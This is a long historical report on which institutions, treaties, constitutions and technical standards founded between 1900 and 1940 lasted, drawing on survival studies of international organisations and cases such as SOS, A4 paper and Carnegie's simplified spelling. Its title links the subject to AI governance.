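# Which deliberate efforts of 1900–1940 to shape the future lasted, and what they suggest for AI governance

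## What the founders of 1900–1940 set out to build, and how persistence is judged

Between about 1900 and 1940, governments, rich donors, engineers and reformers created many institutions, treaties, funds and technical standards that they meant to last for generations. Some still operate, including the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which helps states settle disputes without fighting and dates back to a treaty of 1899, and the National Park Service, which the US Congress created in 1916. The League of Nations, the first worldwide political organisation of states, closed in 1946. Governments agreed in 1907 to set up an international court for ships captured in war, but it never opened. All of these were deliberate efforts, meaning institutions, rules or funds whose founders said in writing that they were meant to shape conditions beyond the founders' own time.

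### From the Hague conferences to the Second World War

In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia proposed a conference to halt the growth of armaments. *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)* (Baker 2009) reports that he invited 59 states and that 26 sent delegations, only six of them from outside Europe. His motives were probably mixed. Russia was struggling to keep pace with British and German arms spending, but the Tsar was also interested in the work of Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who thought war was becoming a less workable way for states to get what they wanted. After ten weeks the delegates had produced three conventions, on settling disputes, land war and war at sea, but had not agreed to limit arms, which was the purpose of the conference. A second conference in 1907 drew 43 delegations, none of them from Africa, and produced 13 conventions. Governments planned a third for 1915,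 but by then they were at war, as the European history encyclopedia EHNE notes.

Industry had made a few people rich enough to found institutions on their own. Andrew Carnegie, the steel manufacturer, retired in April 1901 and, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *A Philanthropist at Work*, became a full-time philanthropist. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Letters to Andrew Carnegie* (2019) lists thirteen of his trusts, funds and foundations dated between 1901 and 1911, including a trust for the Scottish universities and several funds for people who risked their lives to save others. He also paid for the Peace Palace in The Hague, the home of the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

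The First World War gave governments a reason to try something larger than conferences. At Paris in 1919 the victors founded the League of Nations, and in 1928 governments renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact. The Great Depression then undermined some of what they had built. In January 1930, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History*, six governments and Switzerland signed the convention that set up that bank in Switzerland, chiefly to collect and pass on the reparations Germany owed for the war. The plan behind it was supposed to settle reparations for good. A banking crisis struck Germany in the summer of 1931, a one-year pause in payments followed, and in July 1932 the governments cancelled the payments altogether. The bank had lost its main job after two years, but it still exists today.

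War returned in 1939. *The League of Nations* (Maiolo and Robson, 2025) dates the League's end to 18 April 1946, when it handed its buildings, assets and archives to the United Nations.

### Which efforts count as cases

These founders often said openly how far ahead they were looking. The Tsar's foreign minister told other governments that the conference would be "a happy augury for the opening century", in the translation The Spectator printed in September 1898. Congress required the new park service to leave the parks "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations" (National Park Service, *NPS Organic Act of 1916*). Carnegie looked furthest ahead, and his letter of December 1910 gave the trustees of his peace endowment a task that was to run "from century to century without end" (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Epitome of the Purpose, Plans and Methods of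 the Carnegie Endowment*, 1919).

Statements like these are the basis for choosing cases. An effort qualifies if people founded or adopted it between about 1900 and 1940 and left a written aim that reached past their own time. The dates are approximate, so the Hague conventions of 1899, which came into force in September 1900, are included. Efforts qualify regardless of how they turned out or whether anyone today approves of them, so the cases can include failures and programmes that did lasting harm. Arrangements that became permanent by accident are excluded, however important they are now.

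This report has to include failures to avoid survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted. Suppose nine in ten of the international bodies that survived from this period had a permanent office. If nine in ten of the defunct bodies had one too, the office doesn't explain why the others survived. Failures are easy to overlook because they leave so little behind. People can still visit the Peace Palace, but the International Prize Court, which was meant to rule on captured ships, left only a convention that governments signed in October 1907 and never ratified. Baker reports that commentators at the time expected this, because national laws differed too much and a country that had captured a ship didn't want foreign judges to overrule its own courts.

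A rule that relies on written aims can mislead, because people write down aims they do not hold. In the preamble to the League of Nations Covenant, the member governments named international cooperation, peace and security as their purposes. Maiolo and Robson argue that the League's overriding purpose was instead to secure control of the world's resources, weapons and populations for the victorious powers, and that talk of neutral expertise helped to hide this. Other historians judge the League more favorably. Susan Pedersen, for example, has credited it with spreading international norms (shared expectations about proper conduct, whether or not they are written into law), some of which lasted. If Maiolo and Robson are right, a body could depart from its founding text while doing just what its founders wanted. The written aim is still the better yardstick, since anyone can check it and nobody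 can revise it afterwards.

### Four questions inside "did it last?"

It sounds as if one could simply look up whether an institution lasted. But the question has at least four parts, and they can have different answers:

- **Formal survival:** does the body, treaty or fund still exist in law under a continuous identity?
- **Functional survival:** does anyone still do the work, whether the original body or another?
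- **Loyalty:** does the body still pursue the aim that its founders stated?
- **Effect:** is the world different because of it?

In an imaginary example, nine governments set up a Locust Bureau in 1912 to free their farmers from locusts permanently. Its clerks collect telegraphed reports of swarms from frontier posts and wire warnings to the districts downwind. In 1951 a new agricultural agency with its own aircraft takes over the warnings and hires most of the clerks. Nobody dissolves the Bureau, so it keeps its treaty, its villa and a staff of six, who support themselves by testing weedkillers for manufacturers. Meanwhile, swarms have become rare.

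The Bureau has survived formally, and its work continues in another building. It does badly on loyalty, because the nine governments wrote nothing about weeds. These facts don't establish whether it had an effect. Its warnings may have thinned out the swarms, but so may new insecticides or a run of dry years. To find out, someone would have to compare districts that received the telegrams with similar districts that did not. If the governments had dissolved the Bureau in 1951, it would have failed the test of formal survival, although the farmers would not have noticed the change.

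The new agency in the tidier version is a successor, meaning a body that formally takes over the functions, staff or assets of a dissolved one. The turn to weedkillers in the untidy version is drift, meaning a change in what a surviving body does that moves it away from its founders' stated aim.

Drift is harder to identify in real cases because it requires a close reading of what the founders wrote. The founders of the Bank for International Settlements gave it a second task besides reparations, which was to promote cooperation among central banks, and after 1932 that became most of what it did. The bank drifted completely if judged by the reparations work it was named for, but hardly at all if judged by the second task. Congress gave the park service two duties in one sentence, to conserve the parks and to provide for people's enjoyment of them. A superintendent who builds a road to a viewpoint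 helps people enjoy the park but conserves it less well. Carnegie authorised a change of subject in advance by telling his trustees that once civilised nations had given up war, they should choose the next most degrading evil and work on that.

Researchers have often recorded only whether an organisation formally exists. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, notes that one dataset on regional organisations lists the Organization of Central American States as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992, although it folded after 1973 and re-emerged only in 1993, under another name. Gray looked instead at what international economic organisations had done since 1950. An organisation counted as alive if it held at least one internal meeting a year and made some progress on its stated mandate. "Zombies" kept their offices open and did a little, but made no such progress. About 52% were alive,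 nearly 38% were zombies and around 10% were in effect dead. The sample covers only economic bodies after 1950, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for 1910. They do show that a large share of organisations can continue to exist without making progress on their mandates.

Even the functional answer can mislead if it is based on a single moment. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, sorts organisations into four states (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) by tracking how often they meet and how much they produce, each compared with the organisation's own past. One example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. By the late 1950s the aid had wound down, and the members were still meeting but producing less and less. An observer in 1958 might reasonably have concluded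 that the organisation would not last. But the members used the meetings to renegotiate its purpose, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took on economic data, country reviews and development assistance.

Gray stresses that none of the four states shows whether an organisation does its job well. A busy organisation may produce work of little consequence, and one that is winding down may have achieved its purpose, so effectiveness needs separate evidence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration easily passes the formal test and is still working. Its *History* describes services for disputes among states, state entities, intergovernmental organisations and private parties. (An intergovernmental organisation, or IGO, is a body with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings.) But the court began weakly as a substitute for war. By Baker's count, states brought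 it four cases in the eight years between the two Hague conferences, while Britain fought the Boers in South Africa and the Tsar who had called the first conference fought Japan. That count doesn't show whether any of the four cases prevented a war, which would have mattered a great deal.

Treaties and norms pose a slightly different problem, because they may have no meetings to count. The Hague rules on land warfare have lasted as law. They are still in force, and the Nuremberg tribunal held that the 1907 version had become customary international law. But it is much harder to tell how many prisoners or townspeople they have protected, since an atrocity that a commander decided against leaves no record.

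### Rules people want to keep and rules they are tempted to break

Some rules are much easier to sustain than others, for reasons that have little to do with how well they were drafted. Driving on the left in Britain is a coordination standard, a shared rule that each person wants to follow as long as others do. A driver who switches to the right gains nothing and may die. People can disagree strongly about which side to choose, but once everyone drives on the left, even those who preferred the right want to keep left.

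In a restraint agreement, each party agrees not to do something that would benefit it if it acted alone. Suppose the only two bakers in a town agree to close on Sundays. If both close, each earns 100 a week. If one opens anyway, he takes customers from the other and earns 130, while the other earns 60. If both open, the extra wages leave each with 90. Each baker earns more by opening, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both close than when both open. The agreement can still hold, because each baker can see whether the other is open and respond by opening the next Sunday. For this to work, the bakers have to watch each other, and the response has to reduce the other's earnings enough to matter. The agreement is harder to sustain if the bakers work in separate towns or if one expects to sell his business soon.

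Many real rules combine coordination with restraint. The Hague delegates of 1899 agreed how navies should mark their hospital ships, which is coordination, because every navy gains from a mark that all the others recognise. The promise not to fire on a marked ship is restraint. Limits on armaments are almost entirely restraint, and the same delegates made no progress on them.

Judging an organisation by its survival requires considering how hard its problem was. Gray (2018) points out that states may need little or no organisation for a pure coordination problem, and that they build secretariats and budgets for harder ones. A stagnant organisation may therefore have had a hard task rather than a bad design. Comparing a screw-thread standard with a disarmament treaty mostly shows the difference between these two kinds of problem, not whether engineers are better founders than diplomats.

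Founders can also include terms in a rule that affect how long it lasts. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law or decision, as when a tennis club requires three-quarters of its members to agree before it changes its rule on white clothing. A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a fixed date unless it is renewed, as when a parking scheme lapses after five years if the council does nothing. Both devices change what a rule's survival shows. If the clothing rule is sixty years old and 70% of the members dislike it, it has lasted almost entirely because of the three-quarters requirement. If the parking scheme is in its thirtieth year, a majority has backed renewing it five times.

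## How many international bodies and constitutions survived

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Scholars of international relations had long assumed that such organisations rarely close, because governments that spent years negotiating one would rather keep a mediocre organisation than start again. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) reports a similar share, 200 of 534, using the Correlates of War project, which collects historical data on states and conflict. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni built her dataset largely from the same project's list.

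Both lists leave out bodies that other IGOs created. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites earlier research on 1981–1992 which found that these bodies ceased to exist at a clearly higher rate, so including them would probably raise the share that ceased to exist.

### How organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sorts the deaths into five kinds:

- **Succession (61 cases):** a successor replaces the body, as the United Nations replaced the League.
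- **Dissolution (58):** the members agree to close it, as the Warsaw Pact's did in 1991, or so many leave that fewer than three remain.
- **Disuse (48):** the body fades away. Ten years without activity count as death, even if the treaty still exists on paper.
- **Merger or absorption (40):** the body joins with another or becomes part of it.
- **Expiry (4):** the founding treaty runs out, as the European Coal and Steel Community's did in 2002.

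In a few cases, it is unknown how they ended. Expiry is rare, partly because most founders set no end date.

Of the 218 organisations that died, 101 were succeeded by or merged into another body that took over at least some of their work, so the work survived a good deal more often than the organisations did. Only about a fifth of all 561 organisations ended without a formal heir, and some of those had an informal one. The International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, founded in 1902, tried to get countries to use the same names for drugs. It had only nine members when the First World War cut off travel and money, and it soon stopped working. After 1948 the World Health Organization did the job.

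Absorption can be even less disruptive. The International Bureau of Education became an intergovernmental organisation in 1929 and sent more than 600,000 books to prisoners of war during the Second World War, partly funded by issuing its own stamps. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) describes how it kept much of its independence when it joined UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 1969, although the dataset counts it as a death.

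The lists also err in the other direction by counting inactive bodies as alive. *IGO overview of changes in v2.3* records the rule used to revise the Correlates of War list, which was to treat an organisation as alive unless someone could confirm that it was dead. Inactive bodies, which Gray calls "zombies", made up about 42% of the economic bodies that were not in effect dead. If the same share applied to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 343 survivors, about 145 of them would be zombies. The share may well be different for postal unions or weather services, so this is only a rough guide to how many inactive bodies a live-or-dead count could include as alive. Some dormant bodies do recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused its turn as president, and started again in 2012.

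### When they ended

IGOs ended in waves. Only one ended between 1900 and 1909. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, the share of existing IGOs that ended was 19% in the 1910s, 18% in the 1920s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. The rate fell to 5% in the 1980s, before the end of the Cold War pushed it back up to 18% in the 1990s. IGOs with only European members fared by far the worst in the interwar period. Of these, 78% ended in the 1930s, and 67% of those in existence in the 1940s ended in that decade.

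The early percentages rest on few cases. The 19% for the 1910s, for example, represents eight organisations. But the timing is hard to put down to chance. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni groups the years by events instead of by decade, she counts 16 deaths in 1914–1923, none in 1924–1928, 15 in 1929–1938 and 19 in 1939–1949.

The average age at death was 23 years, and about half of the deaths came within 20 years of founding. This average doesn't measure the life expectancy of an IGO, because it leaves out every organisation that still exists. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, used a method that accounts for surviving organisations and put median survival at about 65 years in a sample of 150 IGOs. Both studies find that IGOs are most likely to die in their early decades.

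### Which kinds lasted

To find out which traits go with survival, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazard model. The hazard is the risk that an organisation which has lasted this long will end now. The model starts from a baseline risk that varies with age, and estimates how much each trait multiplies that risk when the other traits in the model stay the same:

hazard at age *t* = baseline hazard at age *t* × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

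Each *x* is a trait, such as having a technical purpose, and each *b* is its estimated coefficient. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the risk, and one of −0.69 halves it. "Proportional" means the multiplier is the same at every age.

A body's risk of death was fairly clearly related to its purpose. Technical and scientific bodies had about 40% less risk than economic ones. Security bodies had no clearly higher risk than economic ones when every kind of death counted. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treated successions and mergers as survival, security bodies had about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones, and technical bodies had about half. So governments often moved a closed technical body's work elsewhere, but alliances usually ended without a successor or merger.

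The model estimates that European bodies were seven times as likely to end as global ones, but there are two reasons to discount this result. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance once successions and mergers count as survival, which suggests that much of it reflects reorganisation. The model also associates restricting membership by geography, which regional bodies normally do, with a much lower likelihood of ending, so the two estimated effects work in opposite directions. The raw difference is smaller, with 28% of global bodies having ended, against 41% of regional ones.

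Each additional member state was associated with about a 3% lower risk of an organisation ending. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured membership when the organisation ended, or in 2015 if it still existed. She warns that success may attract members, which would make size partly a result of survival. Decolonisation adds to the problem because a body that lasted until the 1960s could recruit dozens of new states. Membership at the start of a crisis is a fairer test. IGOs that survived the First World War averaged 14 members in 1914, compared with seven for those that didn't. For 1939–1949, the averages were much closer, at 23 and 20.

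The First World War also allows a comparison between organisations with different purposes, because they all faced the same shock. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an intergovernmental organisation as a casualty if it ended during the war or within about ten years afterwards.

| Purpose | IGOs in 1914 | Ended by 1929 | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| Social | 12 | 4 | 33% |
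| Economic | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Judicial | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| General purpose | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Two security bodies and two courts are too few for meaningful percentages. The total number of organisations that ended is also slightly uncertain, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's text describes 17 and her table has 16. The finding that technical bodies survived more often is better supported. If 16 of the 47 organisations had ended at random, two or fewer technical bodies would have been among them only about once in 200 tries. Nine of the 12 European bodies ended, compared with four of the 25 global ones, and 47 cases are too few to tell how much of the technical bodies' advantage came from being global rather than from their purpose.

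Technical bodies lost their survival advantage in 1929–1938, when they ended at a rate of 29% per decade, slightly above the 24% for all others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that they ran out of money. A finance ministry short of cash can cut a scientific bureau with little opposition. Technical bodies regained their advantage in the Second World War, when their rate was 16%, against 38% for the others, perhaps because governments at war with each other still want a common system of weights and measures.

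Debre and Dijkstra instead explain survival by staff size. In their sample, 36 IGOs had died outright, 16 had been replaced and nine had become part of another body. The number of member states, wars between members and falling national income did not predict death. Over the whole period from 1815, IGOs with more than 50 staff had less than a quarter of smaller bodies' risk of dying. Only four large bodies in the sample died: the League, the commission that ran the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation Comecon, and an intergovernmental computing bureau. A larger staff could plausibly help a body survive, because staff can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money.

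Two features of the study probably exaggerate the effect. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Where numbers were missing, Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if descriptions of it gave no sign of a large staff. Failed organisations leave fewer records, so some large ones may have been misclassified. The researchers also added several prominent bodies to their random sample, including the UN, the International Monetary Fund and NATO, which are all large and still exist. A secretariat of 51 people does not guarantee survival, but I expect these choices weaken the finding rather than overturn it.

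### The bodies founded between 1900 and 1940

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives no separate figure for organisations founded between 1900 and 1940, but an earlier version of the Correlates of War list allows a rough count. *Codebook for Correlates of War 2 International Governmental Organizations Data Set* (Pevehouse and Nordstrom, 2003) gives start and end dates for 495 international governmental organisations up to about 2000. Of the 71 that began between 1900 and 1940, 49 had ended by then and 22 (31%) still existed.

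Some entries in the list are wrong. The International Prize Court appears as an organisation that operated from 1907 to 1914, but it never opened. The International Institute of Agriculture has a start date of 1889, but governments founded it in 1905. The list also treats today's civil aviation organisation as the same body as its predecessor of 1919. Correcting these three errors leaves the share of survivors at about 30%.

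A modest practical purpose improved an organisation's chances of survival but fell far short of guaranteeing it. The survivors include the International Labour Organization and the Bank for International Settlements, but many work on less prominent subjects such as refrigeration, animal diseases, sea charts, wine and roads. Plenty of similarly low-profile bodies closed, including the International Association of Seismology (1903–1922) and the International Association for Public Baths and Cleanliness (1912–1923).

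Of the 49 organisations that ended, 37 had done so by the end of 1950 and another ten by the end of 1969. Only two ended later, including the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureau, which a successor replaced in 1985. An organisation from this period that still existed in 1970 was very likely to last to the end of the century.

Of the 31 intergovernmental organizations (IGOs) that came through the First World War, 14 (45%) still existed in 2015, about twice as many as the survival rates for each decade would predict. The shares of all IGOs that survived each decade from the 1930s to the 2000s were 74.6%, 71.0%, 82.3%, 84.3%, 88.0%, 94.9%, 82.3% and 92.4%. Multiplied together, these come to about 23%, which would leave seven of the 31.

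The forecast fails because these 31 organisations differed from the average. Seventeen were technical and 20 were open to all states. All were at least 15 years old by 1930, whereas governments kept adding new bodies to the wider population. New bodies were more likely to end. In 1939–1949, 55% of IGOs less than ten years old did so, about twice the overall rate.

A simplified example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all organisations are sturdy and lose 5% of their number each decade, while the other half are fragile and lose 35%, and new foundings keep the mix constant. After eight decades, 35% of a starting group survives, nearly all of them sturdy. Someone who applied the overall death rate of 20% a decade would predict only 17%. The group's death rate falls over time because the fragile organisations drop out, even though none grows stronger with age. The falling death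 rate among older IGOs therefore doesn't by itself show that age protects them.

### When members leave

Most organisations can survive losing a member, so withdrawals are distinct from deaths. *Hello, goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. It found that states tended to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when other states had already left, and that nationalism was not the main driver.

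When a member leaves an international body, the effect depends on which member it is and what the body can do without it. In November 1936 Germany renounced the conventions behind the commissions that governed shipping on the Rhine, the Danube, the Elbe and the Oder. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again. The Danube commission had unusual powers for an international body, including collecting tolls, borrowing money and issuing binding rules, but it did not survive once Germany, and later the Soviet Union, controlled the river. The Rhine commission survived because the western Allies held the Rhine after the war, and it still operates.

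UNESCO had more room to adapt. According to Debre and Dijkstra, its secretariat led the response to the budget shortfall when the United States stopped paying its contributions in 2011, and the organisation kept going. A much larger test began in January 2026, when President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements. That number is not comparable with the 200 withdrawals since 1945, because many of the 66 are UN offices or other bodies that would not qualify as IGOs.

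### National constitutions

Constitutions are the most ambitious attempts to bind later generations, but they tend not to last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that constitutions written since 1789 have a life expectancy of about 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next.

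Many of the constitutions written in Europe after the First World War lasted less than 20 years. Poland replaced its 1921 constitution in 1935. Spain's 1931 constitution fell with the republic in 1939. Ireland replaced its 1922 constitution in 1937 with one that is still in force.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 also remained formally in force after it stopped constraining the government. The Nazis never repealed it, but in March 1933 parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws in breach of it. Latvia's constitution of 1922 lost its force after a coup in 1934 and stayed out of use under Soviet rule, but in 1993 the Latvian parliament brought the same text fully back into effect.

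Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend, were more detailed and had more groups involved in making them. Mexico's 1917 constitution is still in force, but it has been amended hundreds of times, so it is debatable how much of the founders' work has survived. Debre and Dijkstra found no similar benefit from amendment clauses in the treaties that set up intergovernmental organizations, possibly because member states can change any treaty if they all agree, even without such a clause.

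## Technical standards that their users keep in force

A technical standard can last without the staff and funding that an organisation needs. Germans buy A4 paper because it fits their printers, folders and envelopes, without a secretariat to make them do so or fines for ordering another size. A standard can therefore outlast the body that wrote it, but its users also have good reason not to switch to a better one. Engineers and officials working between 1900 and 1940 got most of the world to share a distress signal, electrical terms and, eventually, paper sizes. Campaigns in the same period to change English spelling, the calendar and the language of diplomacy had eminent supporters but achieved very little.

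### When it pays to switch

Suppose two workshops repair each other's machines, and each must choose a screw thread. If both use the old thread, each gains 10 a year from sharing parts. If both use a newer and better one, each gains 12. If they choose differently, the parts don't fit and neither gains anything. Once both use the same thread, a workshop that switches alone loses its entire gain, so neither switches, and even the worse thread can last indefinitely.

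With many workshops, each has to guess what the others will do. Let *p* be the share that a workshop expects to use the new thread, and suppose that a thread's value rises in proportion to its users. A workshop that stays gets 10 × (1 − *p*). One that switches gets 12 × *p*, minus the cost of new tools, say 4. Switching pays when 12*p* − 4 is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 14/22, or about 64%. In general, it pays when

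*p* > (old benefit + switching cost) / (old benefit + new benefit)

If a workshop expects half the others to switch, its expected payoff is 5 if it stays and 2 if it switches, so it stays. If every workshop expects this, none of them switch. If they each expect 80% of the others to switch, the payoff is 2 for staying and 5.6 for switching, so they all switch.

If no thread is in use yet, the old benefit is zero and the threshold falls to 4/12, or 33%. Giving away tools in a trade that already has a thread would lower the threshold only from 64% to 45%. Once everyone has adopted the new thread, it is similarly hard to displace, because a workshop would pay 4 to go back only if it expected about 73% of the others to go back too.

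The threshold shows when a workshop gains by following the others, not whether the change is worth making. In this example, a complete switch leaves each workshop with 8 in the first year, down from 10. But if the tools last ten years, the cost spread over that time is only 0.4 a year, so each workshop gets 11.6 a year and the threshold drops to 47%. Reform should therefore be easier if reformers can wait for old equipment to wear out.

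### A distress signal for ships

Ship radio was so new in 1906 that a common distress signal had few established practices to replace. Operators for Marconi's company, which dominated the business, called for help with the letters CQD, while German stations had begun to use three dots, three dashes and three dots. In November 1906, delegates from 27 countries met in Berlin and chose the German signal, which became known as SOS.

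The English text in the Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) required a station that heard a ship's distress signal to stop all other traffic until the exchange about the emergency was over. If the ship had not called a particular station, every station that heard it had to answer. This duty also applied to naval and military stations, which were exempt from nearly everything else in the convention.

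A sinking ship has no reason to send anything but SOS, since a call that nobody recognises won't bring help. Answering takes the rescuer's time and money, so governments backed goodwill with enforceable rules. Private companies needed a licence to run a ship's radio, and a government could withdraw the licence or the operator's certificate for breaking the rules. If a ship kept breaking them and its own government did nothing, other countries could refuse its messages.

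The delegates found it harder to agree where a company profited from incompatibility. Marconi's company had refused to handle messages from rivals' equipment, which gave shipowners a reason to choose Marconi. The convention required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system they used. A separate agreement, described in ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*, extended the duty to messages between ships, but six governments, including those of Britain, Italy and Japan, stayed out of it. The *Titanic*'s operators were still sending the older distress call, CQD, as well as SOS in April 1912, almost four years after the convention came into force.

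The convention had no end date. A government could leave with a year's notice, but the treaty stayed in force for the others, and each conference had to set the time and place of the next. The original rules have grown into the Radio Regulations, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says run to more than 1,000 pages and cover about 40 kinds of radio service.

Governments replaced Morse code at sea on a fixed schedule. Between 1992 and February 1999, large ships had to adopt a system of satellites, beacons and automatic digital calls. Because everyone faced the same deadline, no shipowner had to guess what the others would do. SOS had been the main radio distress signal for about 90 years. My Sailing Course's *SOS* notes that it is still a recognised call for help and that a sailor can send it with a lamp.

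### From electrical terms to ISO

In June 1906, 33 delegates from 13 countries met in London to found the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They wanted every country to use the same names and ratings for electrical machinery. *Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy 2007) traces many later practices to this meeting. Each country's technical societies formed a committee, which cast the country's single vote. The commission published a decision in its own name only if the vote was unanimous. Otherwise it listed which countries had voted for and against. A country's engineers could therefore join without fear that foreigners would impose a standard on them.

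The first international body for standards in general, the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA), followed in 1926 and did less well. Most of its active members were continental European countries that used metric units. Britain and the United States, which used inches, never fully took part. The American association joined on 16 October 1929, less than two weeks before the stock market crash. ISA had to create separate committees for inch and metric screw threads. It did agree on a ratio for converting inches to millimetres and on where to put the soundtrack on cinema film, and in 1940 one of its committees approved the prefix "nano-".

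The war stopped both bodies and made the cost of separate standards obvious. In March 1945 *The Economist* estimated that differences between British and American screw threads alone had added at least £25 million to the cost of the war. By then the Allies had set up a temporary standards committee, due for review after two years, and its members began to plan a permanent successor.

A dispute with the old federation, ISA, nearly disrupted the founding of the new body. ISA's Swiss secretary, Huber-Ruf, maintained that its council members' terms had expired, that he was still in office, and that he should become director of the new body. The delegates who met in London in October 1946 dropped ISA as a co-sponsor and went ahead without it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) became official in April 1947, after the required 15 national bodies had ratified its constitution.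 It inherited many of ISA's committees and procedures, so ISA's work outlasted the organisation. The IEC joined as ISO's electrical division, keeping its name and technical independence, and still exists.

Neither body is an IGO, because their members are national standards committees, so neither appears in the counts that show a comparatively low death rate for technical IGOs. Their members also had an unusual reason to keep paying. In 1921 the American standards committee, short of money, asked the Carnegie Corporation, Carnegie's largest foundation, for help. James Angell of the corporation replied, "The work ought to be carried out by the industries." The committee admitted trade associations and firms, partly because it needed their dues, and so came to depend on people who used its standards.

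The coordination game doesn't explain who would take the trouble to write a standard in the first place. Yates and Murphy's later history, *Engineering Rules* (2019), offers part of an answer. According to a summary of the book by CASBS, a Stanford research centre, the engineers who began this work in the 1880s wanted to prove their standing as a profession. Yates told MIT News that the engineers' organisations form an "invisible infrastructure" between government regulation and market forces.

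### How German paper became A4

Cutting a sheet of A4 in half across its longer side produces two sheets with the same shape as the original. For a sheet of width *w* and height *h*, this requires *h*/*w* = *w*/(*h*/2), so *h* must be √2 times *w*. The largest sheet, A0, has an area of one square metre, and halving it four times produces A4.

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist who has written a detailed history of paper sizes, found the idea in a German professor's letter of 1786 and in a French tax law of 1798 that people soon forgot. Shortly before the First World War, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald promoted a "world format" with the same proportions. *Paper formats according to DIN standard* (2021) notes that it failed to catch on. The design's elegance therefore can't explain why it succeeded in 1922.

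By then a national standards body, the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), could bring the interested parties together. According to DIN's *Happy birthday, A4!* (2022), the institute published the sizes on 18 August 1922, after all sides had agreed on them, and the directorate of the State Railway became the first user in autumn 1923. German offices had been using many different formats, so no single rival had most of the users. In the workshop example, if users were split equally among five old threads, each thread would be worth 2 to a user instead of 10, and the threshold would fall from 64% to 43%.

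The sizes spread slowly. Kuhn lists eight other countries that had adopted them by 1939. Britain followed in 1959 and France in 1967. In 1975 the format became an ISO standard and the UN's document size. In 1977 a German carmaker sorted its incoming mail and found that 88 of 148 countries were using the A series. Kuhn concludes from these changeovers that governments have to switch first, and that businesses then follow within about 10–15 years.

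### Carnegie's simplified spelling

Andrew Carnegie believed that English could become a world language and help bring peace if it were easier to spell. In 1906 he agreed to fund a Simplified Spelling Board in New York, at first with $15,000 a year and later $25,000. Its members included Mark Twain, a Supreme Court justice and the editors of leading dictionaries. The board's *Handbook of Simplified Spelling* says that they took on the task "in the interest of the coming generations".

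They began with 300 words, many of which dictionaries already listed with a simpler spelling. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered the government printer to use the list in August 1906. Newspapers ridiculed him. On 12 December, as Greg Daugherty recounts for the History Channel, the House of Representatives voted 142 to 25 to withhold money for printing documents in unconventional spelling, and Roosevelt gave in.

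The board carried on for another 13 years. It reported that 57% of the American colleges it surveyed in 1916 accepted its spellings and only 18% were opposed. But fewer than 25% had agreed to use simpler spellings in their own publications and letters, and the board had a strong incentive to report high acceptance. Carnegie complained in 1915 that he saw no change in New York. Even the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which he had founded, kept the old spelling in its reports, according to an article from Reed College.

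Accounts differ on how much Carnegie gave the board and when he stopped. Heinz History Center's *How English Spelling Defeated Andrew Carnegie* says he gave $250,000 and stopped paying in 1915. Other accounts say he gave $283,000 and kept paying until shortly before his death in August 1919. His will left the board nothing, and the board closed in 1920.

Adults who could already spell had little to gain. Most of the benefit would have gone to children who had not yet learned to read and had no say. In the workshop example, the threshold is 70% if the old and new standards are each worth 10 to a user.

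It also did not help much that everyone could read *thru*, since people can easily ignore a reform they understand without adopting it. If two workshops with different threads can still make some parts fit, and so gain 5 from each other instead of nothing, the threshold rises from 64% to 75%, because those who keep the old thread lose less when others switch.

Some critics of simplified spelling accepted that the new spellings might be more efficient but preferred the old ones for their beauty and tradition, a motive that has little to do with coordination (Zimmerman 2010, *Simplified Spelling and the Cult of Efficiency in the “Progressiv” Era*).

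Americans today use some of the spellings on the board's lists, including *center*, *honor*, *plow* and *medieval*. Many of these were already common in American print, so they had a good chance of becoming standard without Carnegie's money. *Frend*, *hav* and *tung*, which had almost no users at first, never came into common use.

### A new calendar and a common language

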